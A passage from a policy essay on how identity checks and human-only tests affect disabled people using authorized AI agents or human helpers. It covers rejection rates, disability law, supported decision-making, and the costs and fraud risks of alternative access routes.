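| Product's code name | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the study's error bounds |
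|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, with fewer rejections |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, with more rejections |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Dingo rejected more than 21% of Black participants. Hedgehog rejected half of all participants, at about the same rate in every group. The true rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up partway through.

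No age group fell outside the bounds, but the oldest group included everyone over 50, so problems among people in their eighties could have gone unnoticed. In an earlier government test, some systems made more errors with people over 60, men, and people with the darkest skin, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

Fatima and colleagues did not report results by disability, which is a serious gap because a blind person may struggle to centre her face in the frame and someone with a tremor may be unable to hold a card still. NIST's guidelines limit face-matching errors. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, summarizes the limits as a false rejection rate below 5% overall, with no demographic group's rate more than 25% worse than the whole population's. If the overall rate were 4%, no group's could exceed 5%. An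 agency can't enforce such a limit for disabled people if nobody measures their error rate.

A credential stored on a smartphone also excludes people who don't have one. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, 72% of disabled American adults owned a smartphone, compared with 88% of other adults. Ownership has risen since then, but some people still share a phone or rely on a basic one.

The next obstacle is logging in. A code that expires in 60 seconds may run out before a screen-reader user finds the right box, and someone who can't see a picture puzzle can't solve it. Research on agents offers little guidance on logins, since some of Kodandaram's participants didn't let their agents handle passwords or banking. If Maria logs in, the website may still refuse her agent, as Amazon has done with Muse. There appear to be no published figures on how often public websites turn away agents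 that disabled people have authorized.

People who can't find an official way to delegate often use an unofficial one. Maria's sister might log in to the benefits website with Maria's password because the site has no option for a helper. If the office's security system detects an unfamiliar device and locks the account, Maria loses access because she accepted help. Reliable figures on these workarounds are hard to find, partly because people have good reason not to admit to them.

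Small failure rates add up over several steps. If five steps each stop 5% of people at random, about 23% will fail at least one (1 − 0.95^5). In practice the failures probably overlap, since someone with no licence may also have no smartphone. Overlap would mean fewer people are shut out overall, but the same people would be stopped each time.

### A human-only test on 10,000 submissions

In this illustrative example, a docket receives 10,000 submissions. People like Maria send 500 of them through assistive agents they have authorized, and a firm's paid typists enter another 1,000 under other people's names. The agency introduces a test that stops 95% of agents and lets every human through.

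| Who submits | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Residents typing for themselves | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Authorized assistive agents | 500 | 25 |
| Paid typists using false names | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,525 |

The test turns away 475 genuine commenters and no false ones, so the false share of the docket rises from 10% to 10.5%.

If the firm used software, the test would do better and stop 950 of the 1,000 false comments. But the firm could pay a puzzle-solving service less than $3 to get those 950 through. To use the same service, Maria would have to give a stranger her name and her comment.

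A remote identity check would be much more effective against the firm, because its typists don't have the neighbours' documents. But even at the lowest rejection rate Fatima and colleagues measured, 10.5%, the check would wrongly reject about 945 of the 9,000 genuine commenters, nearly twice as many as the human-only test. The check's value therefore depends on what those people can do after being rejected.

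### What disability law requires

In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local bodies, and the Rehabilitation Act covers federal agencies. Under the Title II regulations, a public body must communicate with disabled people as effectively as it does with others. It must provide aids such as readers or captions where necessary, and give primary consideration to the aid the person asks for. It must also make reasonable changes to its policies to avoid discrimination. It does not have to change the basic nature of a service or provide aids that would impose an undue burden.

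These duties give Maria a good argument against a strict human-only rule. She could ask the air agency to accept her agent as a reasonable change to its policy. The agency might reply that she can comment by telephone. That reply would be weak if she had to wait 40 minutes and then dictate a table of figures, but stronger if a trained employee answered promptly.

How these duties apply to AI agents is largely untested. It is unclear whether an agent counts as an aid that a public body must accept, or whether a website that works with a screen reader must also work with an agent. It is also unclear how much proof the public body could demand before making an exception.

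Requirements for websites are more specific. A 2024 federal rule requires state and local bodies to meet version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadlines by a year.

| Public body | Must comply from |
|---|---|
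| State or local body with a population of at least 50,000 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller body, or a special district government of any size | 26 April 2028 |

A regional air agency may well be a special district, in which case it has until 2028 to comply, even if it serves millions of people. The rule also covers content that a public body provides through a contractor, so an agency can't avoid it by hiring a company to run its identity checks. It applies to online forms, court PDFs and e-filing portals, according to Duane Morris' *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines by One Year* (2026).

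The Department of Justice granted the delay partly because public bodies lack staff and generative AI can't yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale. The National Federation of the Blind had warned that a delay would severely harm disabled people. The department acknowledged that some disabled people will have to request an accessible document and wait for it. On a docket that closes in 30 days, they could miss the deadline while waiting. The ADA's general duties still apply during the delay.

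The federal rule adopts WCAG 2.1, so it also omits the most relevant part of the standard, the accessible authentication requirements added in version 2.2 in 2023. At level AA, a login may not depend on remembering a password or solving a puzzle unless the site offers another method or allows help, such as a password manager that fills in the box. Level AA still permits puzzles that ask people to recognize objects, such as traffic lights, an exception that the stricter level AAA removes.

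Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers and public bodies to anticipate the needs of disabled people in general and make reasonable adjustments without waiting for a complaint. They can't charge a disabled person for an adjustment. Under this approach, an agency should work out how Maria will get through a new identity check before switching it on. Under EU law, using a digital identity wallet is voluntary, and public services must remain available through other existing means of identification.

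### Recording help without implying incapacity

Some people need help making a decision as well as communicating it. The traditional legal response was to appoint a guardian who decides for them. Under supported decision-making, the person chooses someone to explain the options and help communicate the choice, but makes the decision herself and keeps her legal capacity. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries that have joined it to provide access to such support. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, though some states have passed laws on supported decision-making, beginning with Texas in 2015.

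Suppose Maria wants her sister to help with a benefits application but wants to approve it herself. A power of attorney goes further than this. If the benefits website offers only the roles "applicant" and "representative", her sister has to claim more authority than Maria wants to give her. A third role, "supporter", could let her sister read letters and prepare forms while leaving the final approval to Maria.

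AI could provide some of this support. *Transforming Perceptions*, an opinion article, describes generative AI as a "cognitive partner" that can help people with cognitive disabilities make decisions. But a program that explains the options can also steer the choice. It should present the main alternatives in plain language and ask which one the person wants, instead of asking her to agree to its recommendation. An agency also shouldn't assume that a relative's account matches her own. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI health tools, 14 of the 45 people with cognitive impairment were represented only through interviews with their caregivers.

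A credential could record Maria's decision without saying why she needed help. With invented values, it might contain the following:

```
docket:         clean-air rule
position:       support
decided by:     principal
text approved:  hash 4be19a
approved in:    audio
```

Even the last line reveals too much, because people who approve text by ear are more likely to be blind. Maria's phone should keep that detail and send the agency only the first four lines. The agency doesn't need a field for disability, or a special "assisted" credential that would identify its holders as disabled. If it has another reason to ask about help, it should ask everyone the same question, one that covers a campaign's template and a friend's advice as well as assistive software.

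A benefits office may have a good reason to know who the supporter is, since a relative could pressure Maria or take her payments. It could record the sister's name and role privately, without asking for a diagnosis. It should not require a full log of Maria's conversations with her agent, because people who expect an official to read everything may ask for less help. Weinberg began to avoid swearing, gossip and dark jokes when he knew his app was saving his words.

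### Other routes, their costs and their risks

Adler and colleagues list equitable access as one of four areas that designers of personhood credentials must manage carefully. A public body can provide it in several ways, but each creates some opportunity for fraud.

| Route | Main cost | Opening for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Offices, staff and travel | Forged documents, or an impostor with real ones |
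| Telephone | Staff time and interpreters | Cloned voices and stolen personal details |
| Vouching | Training and checking the people who vouch | One dishonest person can approve many false names |
| Free credentials | Issuing, replacing and supporting them | More people have a credential they could rent out |
| Human helpers | Wages and privacy training | A helper can pressure people or change their answers |
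| Provisional acceptance | Storage and follow-up | A flood of entries that nobody ever confirms |
| Appeal | Trained reviewers and delay | Coached impostors and mass appeals |

Provisional acceptance should start with public comments, where it puts almost no burden on the commenter as long as staff don't treat silence as a denial. It is harder on benefits applicants, because an eligible person could go without money for food if confirmation is slow and the office holds the payment.

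An agency can afford to offer a telephone route on an ordinary docket. If all 475 people from the example called for ten minutes each, the calls would take about 79 hours, or two weeks' work for one employee. If the agency already has a person's number, calling them back on it would stop many impostors. The agency also needs text or video for deaf people, and an in-person option for people who can't use any of these. For someone who can't travel, that may mean a home visit, which is probably too expensive for a comment but reasonable for a benefits claim.

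Vouching helps people who have no documents. NIST's guidelines describe "trusted referees", who can make case-by-case decisions about applicants who fail the normal process, and "applicant references", who vouch for someone they know. A librarian or a disability organization could take on such a role. To limit fraud, the agency could cap how many applicants each person or organization can vouch for, and call a random sample of those applicants. With a cap of 20, a firm would need 50 dishonest participants to create 1,000 false residents. But a low cap could also turn away honest applicants in a town where only one organization is willing to vouch.

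Johnson and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when impostors applied to join their focus groups. They reviewed applications by hand, recruited more people through organizations and required participants to turn their cameras on. If an impostor still got through, they discarded the data from the whole group. That may be sensible in research, but an agency that rejected everyone an organization had vouched for because one of them was an impostor would shut out genuine people.

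Free credentials solve only part of the problem, because the documents needed to get them may cost money. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a personhood credential to anyone with a tax identification number, which would help people without photo ID. But criminals steal these numbers, so the state would need another check, such as a letter to the address in its records. That would make it harder for people who are homeless or have just moved to get a credential.

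Human helpers are useful at every stage. A library employee who helps 30 people comment should not trigger a fraud alert just because they all used the same computer. The agency could give her a helper number and ask each resident to confirm the text without her in the room. She would also need a clear rule against suggesting which side to take.

Anyone who fails a check should be able to appeal to an employee with the power to waive it, rather than being sent back to the same software. The agency should also record which step each person failed and how many appeals succeeded, so that it can learn which checks wrongly turn away the most people. It could do this without asking about disability.
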